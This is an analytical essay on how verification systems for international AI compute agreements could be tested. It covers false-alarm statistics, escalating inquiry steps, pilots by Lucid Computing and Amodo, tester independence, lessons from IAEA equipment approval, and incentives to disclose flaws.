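An alarm doesn't show what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A LessWrong commenter considers this the weakest part of the proposal. The covert adversary argument works only if an alarm means cheating. Cankaya's AI inspectors would raise false alarms, so a prover could keep its violations rare enough to be lost among them, while the verifier gradually learned to ignore the alarms. The commenter adds that the false alarm rate limits what any investigator can establish.

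Arithmetic supports the objection. If the system flags an honest record with probability f, the share of its alarms that are real is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

With s = 0.5 and f = 1 in 10,000, about 83% of alarms are real if one record in a thousand is false, but only about 5% are real if one in 100,000 is false. The verifier doesn't know what share of records is false, so two governments that began with different suspicions could reasonably disagree about what the same alarm meant.

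The verifier can do better by counting alarms over a longer period. At 3,000 checks a day, an honest prover would cause about nine false alarms in a 30-day month. If the parties agree that 19 or more alarms in a month will start a formal inquiry, an honest prover would trigger one by chance roughly once in 35 years. A prover that falsified 0.02% of its records would trigger one in about 95% of months, if every check on a false record raised an alarm. But a prover that falsified 0.001% would add only about one alarm a month and would almost never reach 19.

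The parties can calculate how much cheating the false alarms could hide, and then decide whether that amount matters. If an AI inspector flagged 1% of honest records, there would be about 900 false alarms a month, and the total would often vary by 30 in either direction. A prover could falsify almost 0.1% of its records before the number of alarms was clearly higher than usual. Nobody could thoroughly investigate 900 cases a month anyway. Replay is much better suited to raising formal alarms, provided its own false alarm rate is low.

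Cankaya wants the prover and the verifier to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last, that ends by attributing the mismatch to a technical error or to malice. The working paper leaves open what the steps would be, partly because the question is political. They might look like this:

1. The auditing environment repeats the replay and tries known harmless causes, such as a flipped bit or the previous software version.
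2. The verifier challenges several hundred more records from the same machine and the same hour.
3. The prover brings more detailed logs into the auditing environment.
4. Inspectors from both sides examine the machine.
5. If they find no explanation within an agreed time, both governments receive a joint report that says so.

If honest faults occur independently in one record out of 10,000, there is only a 3% chance that 300 further checks in the second step will produce another alarm. Several more alarms would therefore point to a shared cause. That cause could be a substituted model or a wrongly logged setting, so the inquiry would have to continue.

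The parties also need a limit on how often they accept each harmless explanation. If flipped bits normally account for two alarms a month and then account for ten, something has changed, even if each case looks innocent. In the Yeti2022 failure, investigators could recognise an accident from the hash, but many faults will not leave such a clear sign. Testers could run the whole inquiry procedure on the same prepared failures they use for the auditing environment, and count how many accidental faults it labels as cheating.

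Some cases will remain unexplained, and investigators would have to guess if the only possible verdicts were error and malice. The parties could instead allow a third verdict, "unexplained", and agree on how many of these they will tolerate in a year.

### Publishing and retesting

A useful report would include the plan, the versions of all the equipment, the number of trials, every failure, and any results the testers excluded and why. If the testers find a weakness, they should disclose at once that it exists and how serious it is, but details that would help an attacker can wait until engineers have repaired it. Amodo's correction of its wiping times is another reason to publish the calculations along with the results.

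Large data centres change constantly, and repeating the entire study after each change would be impractical. The parties could agree on which tests each kind of change requires:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the serving software | Honest replays and planted false records |
| New model on the approved list | The same tests, using the new model |
| New type of AI chip | Honest replays, planted records and agreement between the auditing clusters |
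| New tap hardware or firmware | Missed packets, leaks, faults and inspection by both sides |
| New or rerouted cables | Inspection of the site |
| New version of an AI inspector | Labelled cases and an attack by the red team |

Automated tests could run overnight before each software update. A red-team exercise might take months, so the parties could schedule one every year and after any major hardware change. They should also remeasure the false alarm rate after each update, because investigators who compare new alarms with an outdated rate may accuse an honest prover.

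Testers could keep planting violations after the system enters service. Planting ten a month would produce 300 trials in two and a half years, and a sudden drop in the number caught would give early warning that something had stopped working.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that includes several of these stages. The startup is setting up verification equipment in a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic users. The first version covers two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, and the project is to last 18 months.

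The equipment is meant to support claims about where the computing takes place, how the operator uses the computers, and which model is loaded. A device in each server checks the firmware and gives the server an identity that auditors can tie to a location. Another device checks the operator's use of the computers by comparing a signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic. The processors sign statements about the software they are running, as evidence of which model is loaded.

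Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute is in charge of the attacks on it. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Both will publish their results, including negative ones, under rules agreed before testing begins. Whether the testers are fully independent also depends on matters such as who pays them. The red team's attacks will include false statements from processors, false power readings, altered firmware, hidden network channels and physical tampering.

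Lucid lists four targets:

- an error of no more than 10% when estimating computation from an H100's power use;
- detection of an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location;
- detection of network traffic above approved limits;
- repair of all security flaws rated "high" or "critical" that the tests reveal.

Announcing such targets beforehand is unusual and useful, but these are less demanding than they may appear. The location and traffic targets include no detection rate or number of trials. If testers moved the GPUs once and the system detected it, the system would meet the target, but one success shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 5%. The targets also set no limit on false alarms, and none of the four directly measures whether the system would detect the wrong model. The institute could fill these gaps in its own test plan.

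The testbed also differs from the chain of taps, hashes and replay because its network device commits to measurements of the traffic instead of the contents, and never keeps a full copy. That protects customers' privacy, but the verifier can't later replay an answer from the record. Lucid plans to develop prototypes for recomputation and let the red team attack them in its partners' clusters.

### Amodo's pilot and status report

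Amodo's pilot is closer to the chain in Cankaya's design. On a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, it combines network taps with DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues that scores small differences between a recorded answer and its replay. Amodo has separate projects on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. Its post about the pilot doesn't give results, pass marks or the number of chips. The post also describes Lucid's testbed as already running, but Lucid writes of starting the project and still asks readers which claims to attack first.

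Amodo also keeps a status report on the field, the Verification SITREP. According to Lucid, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but grades four practical tasks as "not on track": securing the recomputation servers, reporting results, making sure technicians have installed taps correctly, and physical security with audits. Red-team attacks on recomputation had not started. Lucid has an interest in stressing this gap, because its testbed is meant to fill part of it. Still, the grades are consistent with the published experiments, most of which measure honest replays or single components.

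### From sixteen chips to 100,000

Lucid acknowledges that its testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and confirming that they are installed correctly. Lucid also can't verify what happens on undeclared computers that have no monitoring equipment.

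A small pilot can answer some questions well. If each of 16 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, together they would generate 30,000 answers of 500 tokens in about eight minutes. That would give testers plenty of honest answers to replay, and they could plant as many false ones as they needed. The results would apply to the chips, models and software versions tested.

Rare hardware faults are much harder to measure. Two servers running for the full 18 months give three server-years of data. If the monitoring equipment never failed in that time, the testers could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once per server per year. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers. At that rate, it would have about 34 failures a day, each of which might leave a gap in the record or raise a false alarm.

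The number of installation errors also grows with the size of the site. If technicians fit one device to each of 12,500 servers and install 99.9% of them correctly, about 12 will still be wrong. For a 95% chance that every device is installed correctly, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 240,000. Testers would need about 730,000 installations without an error to support that figure, which is more than any pilot could include. The verifier will therefore have to inspect every device at every large site instead of relying on the technicians' past record.

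The larger a site is, the more its servers' errors cancel out, provided the errors are independent. If each server's power reading were off by 10% in a random direction, the total for 12,500 servers would be off by only about 0.1%. If all the readings were 10% too low for the same reason, the verifier would overlook as much computation as 10,000 chips could do. A prover that wanted to hide work would try to cause this kind of shared error. The testers should therefore report how correlated the servers' errors are, which they can hardly estimate from two servers.

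Other problems don't occur in a pilot this small. A two-server pilot doesn't have several layers of network switches or technicians replacing parts every day, and it can't host a frontier training run. The parties could expand in steps, perhaps from 16 chips to a pod of 256 and then to several thousand. At each step, they could repeat the tests whose results depend on size.

Even a pod of 256 chips would provide only 32 server-years of experience in a year, while a full site with 12,500 servers would provide more than a thousand in a month. The best measurements of rare faults will therefore come from complete installations at large data centres, during a trial period when nobody relies on the results.

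## Who could carry out the tests, and what would make them independent

The companies and governments that own large data centres have something to gain or lose from test results, as do the firms that design verification equipment. Testers need help from at least some of them, so no tester will be completely independent. Readers of a test report therefore need to know who could have influenced it and how.

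### Five kinds of independence

Testers are independent of the *designer* if the designer doesn't choose them, approve their plan or decide what counts as a failure. The designer still has to give them drawings and answer their questions, because a team that spends months figuring out how a tap works has less time to attack it.

Independence from the *funder* means that whoever pays can't cut the fee or withhold the next contract because of a bad result. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more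 truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself. But governments could copy the whole arrangement by having designers pay into a common fund, assigning laboratories by lot and rechecking some of their results.

The *operator* of the data centre can influence a test by controlling access. If it offers two newly cabled racks during a quiet week, the tap will probably perform better than it would elsewhere in the building. Testers should be able to choose the machines and the dates, within limits that protect customers.

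Testers also need the *right to publish*, because a contract can let them test whatever they like and still let the client block the report. The client should be able to delay only the details of unrepaired flaws, and only for a fixed period.

The fifth kind is independence from the *states* whose interests are at stake. A government can influence testers it neither employs nor pays, for example by classifying their findings or withdrawing their security clearances.

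### Four hard cases

The table shows how four common arrangements compare. Each entry answers whether the testers would be independent in that respect.

| Arrangement | Designer | Funder | Operator | Right to publish | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer hires a red team | No | No | Usually | Only if the contract guarantees it | Usually |
| One institute hosts the system and attacks it | Yes, if it controls the plan | Depends who pays | No | Yes, if agreed beforehand | Not from its own government |
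| A national agency tests a system its government wants | Usually | No | Usually | Often limited by secrecy | No |
| The public competes for a bounty | Only if someone else judges the claims | Depends who pays | Yes, but with little access | Depends on the rules | Mostly |

A designer can learn a lot by hiring a red team, and should hire one before anyone else tests the system. The team may be honest and skilled, but the designer decides what it attacks and when it stops. The team's report is therefore good evidence of the flaws it found, but it gives little reason to think that few others remain.

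At Lucid Computing's testbed, an institute both hosts the system and attacks it. This gives the institute control of the test plan and the right to publish. But because it also runs the cluster, it may hesitate to approve an attack that could interrupt its users' work or expose poor security in its own building. However, like a prover, the institute has staff who know the cables, the guards and the maintenance schedule, which an outside red team would take months to learn. A second, outside team could try the attacks that the institute was reluctant to make.

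A national agency is usually under pressure to pass a system its own government wants, and may be under pressure to fail one if ministers oppose the agreement it would verify. The agency can reduce both risks by setting and publishing the pass marks before testing starts. A rival state would still suspect that the agency had kept its most useful findings secret.

A public bounty attracts people the organisers wouldn't have thought to invite. They could attack the software or a copy of the tap at home, but not the walls and cables of a real data centre. If nobody claims the prize, the organisers can't tell whether the system is secure or few people tried. A state that found a flaw might value it far more than the prize.

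### The candidates

No existing body combines all the necessary skills, access and trust. The ratings below are judgements.

| Candidate | Most relevant skill | Access to large clusters | Main conflict of interest | Acceptability to a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Testing AI models | Through agreements with companies | Their government's policy | Low as the only judge |
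| National laboratories and measurement institutes | Inspecting hardware and measuring errors | Some have their own supercomputers | Their government's policy, and sometimes their own designs | Low unless the rival's laboratories also take part |
| Universities | Cryptography, chip security, replay | Small clusters | Grants, and joint work with designers | Moderate if several countries take part |
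| Accredited commercial laboratories | Repeating standard tests | Whatever the client provides | The client pays | Moderate for single components |
| Non-profits such as AVERI | Audit standards | Through agreements with companies | Donors | Depends on the donors and staff |
| Joint teams from rival states | Whatever each side sends | Good, if both states open their sites | Each side's wish to keep secrets | High |
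| International agency | Would have to hire or borrow it | By treaty | The states that fund it | High if both rivals help govern it |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the capabilities and risks of frontier models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which could help attack a tap in a test. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton proposes extending the government's work to compute, calls verification the next frontier after AISI, and credits the institute with attracting technical staff from American AI companies. The UK government's related request, *Secure AI infrastructure*, doesn't adopt this outsider's recommendation. It seeks information from data centre operators, network suppliers and verification specialists, but doesn't set up a programme to test verification systems.

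AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and evaluates AI models, particularly for national security risks. Both institutes could learn to test monitoring equipment, but that is a different job from testing models. NIST's measurement scientists and the laboratories that run its hash tests have skills closer to those needed.

US national laboratories such as Sandia have decades of experience with warhead monitors, and several national laboratories run supercomputers with tens of thousands of accelerators. Their experience may also mislead them. One criticism, published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, was that the American specialists who advised international nuclear inspectors were mainly experts in domestic security. A domestic system is designed to protect a site's owner from thieves and disloyal staff, whereas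 an international system has to be designed on the assumption that the owner might cheat. Commercial laboratories that protect data centres for their owners would have to make the same adjustment.

Universities can start with fewer permissions, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test replay on it without access to a company's secrets. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts can come close to representing the equipment a treaty would need. Academic groups could therefore build and attack their own copies of a tap, but they would need a partner to test one in a large data centre.

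AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, mainly works on audits of AI models. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, announced it in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that AVERI aims to help set standards for audits but doesn't perform them. It could use that experience to write rules on who may test a verification system and what they must publish. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. AVERI would have to disclose that connection if it judged a system those companies used, even though the donors may want stricter oversight of their employers.

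An international agency for AI verification would need a treaty or a similar agreement to give it access. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the size and speed of computing resources among the things verification might cover. War on the Rocks suggests a smaller body, a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern jointly. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. It could also commission tests, and because both states would govern it, neither could easily dismiss the results as the other's work.

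### How the IAEA approves inspection equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already has a procedure for testing equipment before relying on it. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists 1,133 surveillance cameras and 964 radiation and other measuring systems in use in 2009. The agency decides what it needs, and member states develop most of the equipment through support programmes.

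Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, describe the main steps:

1. A member state's programme builds prototypes and tries them in working nuclear facilities. The trials show whether inspectors can use the equipment and whether it disrupts the plant.
2. An independent group looks for vulnerabilities. It works under the support programme of a different member state from the one that developed the equipment.
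3. The IAEA checks that the equipment meets its requirements, that it is reliable and secure, and that inspectors have instructions and training. It then authorises the equipment for use.
4. Before installing a system, the agency tests it at headquarters. Equipment that will run unattended typically has to work for 90 days, to match the time between inspectors' visits.

The 90-day test removes units with early faults, but it can't establish long-term reliability. If one unit runs for 90 days without failing, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once a month on average. Haddal and colleagues recommend repeating the vulnerability review after any modification and before the equipment goes into service.

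The IAEA assumes that an adversary state knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably obtain a copy to practise on (Tolk and Zendel 2009, *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*). The state can also make exact counterfeits of the sealed cases and has complete access to everything outside them, including the cables. Cankaya's design assumes a similar adversary.

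Tolk and Zendel discuss equipment that the IAEA shares with a plant's operator, which closely parallels a network tap. The IAEA requires a new vulnerability analysis for each such arrangement, even though the equipment has already passed one. The operator can't open the case unless the IAEA is present, and only the IAEA may install software updates. Operators sometimes ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would let operators alter the data, so the agency has to treat its partner as a potential adversary. They also warn that adding authentication to a finished design may be expensive or even impossible.

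*Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) recommends involving assessors from the start, because waiting until the design is complete to look for weaknesses can waste years of work. According to the paper, the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested this in 1998, and developers later used the method to produce an adhesive seal for the IAEA. Early assessment raises costs and delays deployment, but reduces the risk that the finished product will fail. Assessors who help shape a design also become partly responsible for it, which makes them less independent, so a different team should make the final assessment.

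### What carries over to AI

AI testers could adopt several of these rules with little change. One country's engineers would build the equipment and another's would attack it. Each new site would need its own review, and the attackers would have copies of everything.

However, Haddal and colleagues report that authorisation often takes several years, by which time the security features may be out of date. AI chips and software change faster than nuclear instruments, which is another reason to approve the tap separately from the replay software.

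The IAEA normally withholds detailed instrument data from states, because an operator that knew an instrument's exact errors could divert small amounts of material for a long time and adjust its declarations to stay within the margin. This approach works less well for the AI designs, where the prover runs the models itself and can study the replay software, so it will know roughly how large a mismatch the verifier tolerates. Testers should assume that the prover uses the whole margin, and give their red team the same information.

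The IAEA also depends on the states it inspects and serves. Its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2018–2019* (2018) acknowledges that the agency has no dedicated budget for research and lacks some of the facilities it needs to test equipment. Its later *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* says the agency still relies heavily on extra money and help from member states and other partners to develop new capabilities. The agency deals with this dependence by ensuring that no single state both builds an instrument and reviews its vulnerabilities, and by making the final decision itself.

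An AI agreement would need someone to make that final decision. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools and discussed three in detail. A shared database of public information was the most feasible of the three, because nobody would need a government's permission to create it. Voluntary reporting came next. Mandatory hardware inventories scored low because they would require a central authority. Equipment approval would depend less on a central authority, since two states could approve a tap jointly, but they would need a rule for resolving disagreements.

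### Separate tests or one shared test

Rival states could publish an open design and each build and test their own copies. Each could then use its secret attack methods without revealing them, and neither would have to trust the other's laboratory. They could also start testing before reaching any diplomatic agreement. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants discussed open designs as a way to build confidence that a sensor couldn't send out more information than intended. Publishing a design also helps attackers, but a system that has to withstand a hostile state should be secure even if that state knows the design.

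Who could carry out the tests depends partly on the system. Cankaya's auditing environment lets each party rely on a cluster it trusts, so each can test much of its own equipment. In Harack and colleagues' scheme for a jointly verified data centre, both states would have to test the same building.

If the parties test the system separately, they can end up expecting different numbers of false alarms. Suppose one state measures a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other, using different software, measures 1 in 100,000. After 90,000 checks in a month, the system has raised nine alarms. The first state expected nine false alarms, so it sees nothing unusual. The second expected about one, and would calculate that the chance of nine or more false alarms was less than one in a million. The second state might then accuse the first of cheating, even though both could be reasoning correctly from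 their own tests.

A shared test would give the two sides one set of figures and some practice at working together, as the Joint Verification Experiment did. It would also cost less than two complete programmes. But each side would probably hold back its best attacks while the other was watching, so the system might look more secure than it was.

The parties could therefore run the tests that establish shared facts together and carry out their attacks separately. In the joint tests, they would measure missed packets, mismatches that occur without cheating, and the time needed to investigate an alarm. Each side would then take copies of the system home and attack them in private. The copies would have to be the same version that the parties had tested together.

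### When a state finds a flaw

Private attacks improve a system only if someone reports the flaws. A state that discovers how to hide a training run may prefer to save the method for later. If it finds that a tap leaks secrets, it may keep quiet in the hope of collecting its rival's secrets the same way.

Suppose two states search independently, and each has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw. There is a 36% chance that both find it, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Engineers can repair 84% of such flaws if the states report everything they find, but almost half of the flaws give one side a secret advantage if the states report nothing.

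Keeping a flaw secret also carries a risk, because the rival may find it and use it too. Let G be the value to a state of using the flaw, L its loss if the rival uses it, and q the chance that the rival finds it. Keeping it secret is better than reporting it if

G > qL.

If the loss would be twice the gain, the state should report the flaw when it thinks the rival has more than a 50% chance of finding it. A state that can quietly protect its own site has less to lose, so it has more reason to stay silent. Having many capable testers gives a state more reason to report, because someone else is then likely to find the flaw soon.

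National rules could interfere with the reporting of flaws. The US government has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and restrict what people may tell foreign organisations about unpublished ones. A testing agreement would have to specify which rules applied to a flaw in the shared equipment.

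Mixed teams would make secrets harder to keep, because every member would see the same failure. For private tests, the parties could let each state demand the replacement of a component a few times a year without explaining why. The state could then remove a weakness that worried it without revealing its attack, though the demand would hint at where the flaw was. A state that wanted to exploit the flaw wouldn't demand a replacement, so this arrangement would mainly help states that wanted the system to work.

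### Chinese positions

At Davos in January 2025, Cankaya reports, Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "disorderly competition" among countries in AI could become a "gray rhino", a visible danger that people ignore. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Neither statement amounts to accepting inspections of Chinese data centres. The Chinese regulator's questions to NVIDIA about possible backdoors suggest that any test would have to show both whether foreign equipment could detect violations and what else it could reveal.

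Some prominent Chinese researchers have gone further. In September 2024, scientists including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in Venice to call for international funds for research on AI safety and verification. They said verification methods might eventually let states check one another's declarations of large training runs. Zhang and Lan Xue, also of Tsinghua, later served on the planning committee for *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of priorities for AI safety research. Its section on verification, however, is about whether an AI system works as specified.

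Despite the support for research, China may not yet have specialists ready to test taps. People at a workshop in Berkeley, California, concluded that AI safety research in mainland China was at an early stage but growing, while a community working on verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent". They were judging from outside, and Cankaya notes that they couldn't tell whether Chinese companies were silent about severe risks because of their views or because they were cautious about speaking publicly. A Chinese test team might therefore have to begin with cryptographers, network engineers and nuclear verification specialists who had never worked on AI agreements, though they would at least have had no part in designing the current systems.

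### Who funds the field, and how many testers it has

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, initiated the Berkeley workshop. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits spent two days discussing what to build. They mostly agreed on a first version much like Cankaya's design. Cankaya described the field as "still tiny" and short of skilled people and money.

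AViD, held on 17 May 2026 alongside a major computer security conference, was larger. Two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, gathered more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* names eleven speakers and discussion leaders, nearly all of whom presented ways to produce or protect evidence rather than attacks on someone else's system. The organisers offered small research grants, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field.

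The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal in a call that included verification. Its staff also want government action. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list verification as one of seven areas for preparation, aiming to speed up technologies that would allow "agreements between mutually distrustful parties". They haven't decided whether they want such agreements, because they aren't sure that deliberately pacing AI development would do more good than harm. They chose measures that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if the risks from automated AI research turned out to be small.

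Some people and organisations have several roles in the field. IFP's profile *Miles Brundage* lists AVERI's director as a fellow at IFP and an adviser to the research organisation RAND, which is recruiting engineers to build verification prototypes. Amodo promotes verification, is building a pilot and grades the field's progress. These overlaps are normal in a young field and help people share what they learn, but they make it harder to find a tester who has no stake in the result.

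Attendance at the two workshops gives a rough idea of how many people could carry out the tests. Even if nobody went to both, only about 150 people attended. If a third of them neither design verification systems nor fund them, that leaves 50, of whom perhaps 10 to 20 have the skills to attack network hardware. These proportions are guesses, but one thorough study could use everyone available. A planning group, two red teams and a group of analysts, each with six members, would need 24 people.

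Many more people could learn to do the work. Academic security researchers already know how to attack complicated chips, and in 2025 some of them broke the protections of confidential-computing hardware. Network engineers can trace cables and measure lost packets, and former arms inspectors know how a host can make an inspection difficult. They would need time to learn how AI data centres operate, and someone would have to pay them.

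Amodo, Lucid and RAND are all hiring, and every skilled tester who joins them becomes a designer. Funders could slow the loss of testers by offering multi-year contracts to those who agree not to work for a designer during the contract. They could also reserve part of each grant for an outside attack on whatever the grant produces. Having funders choose the attackers would remove the designer's influence but not the funder's, so a second funder, preferably in another country, should pay for some of the tests.
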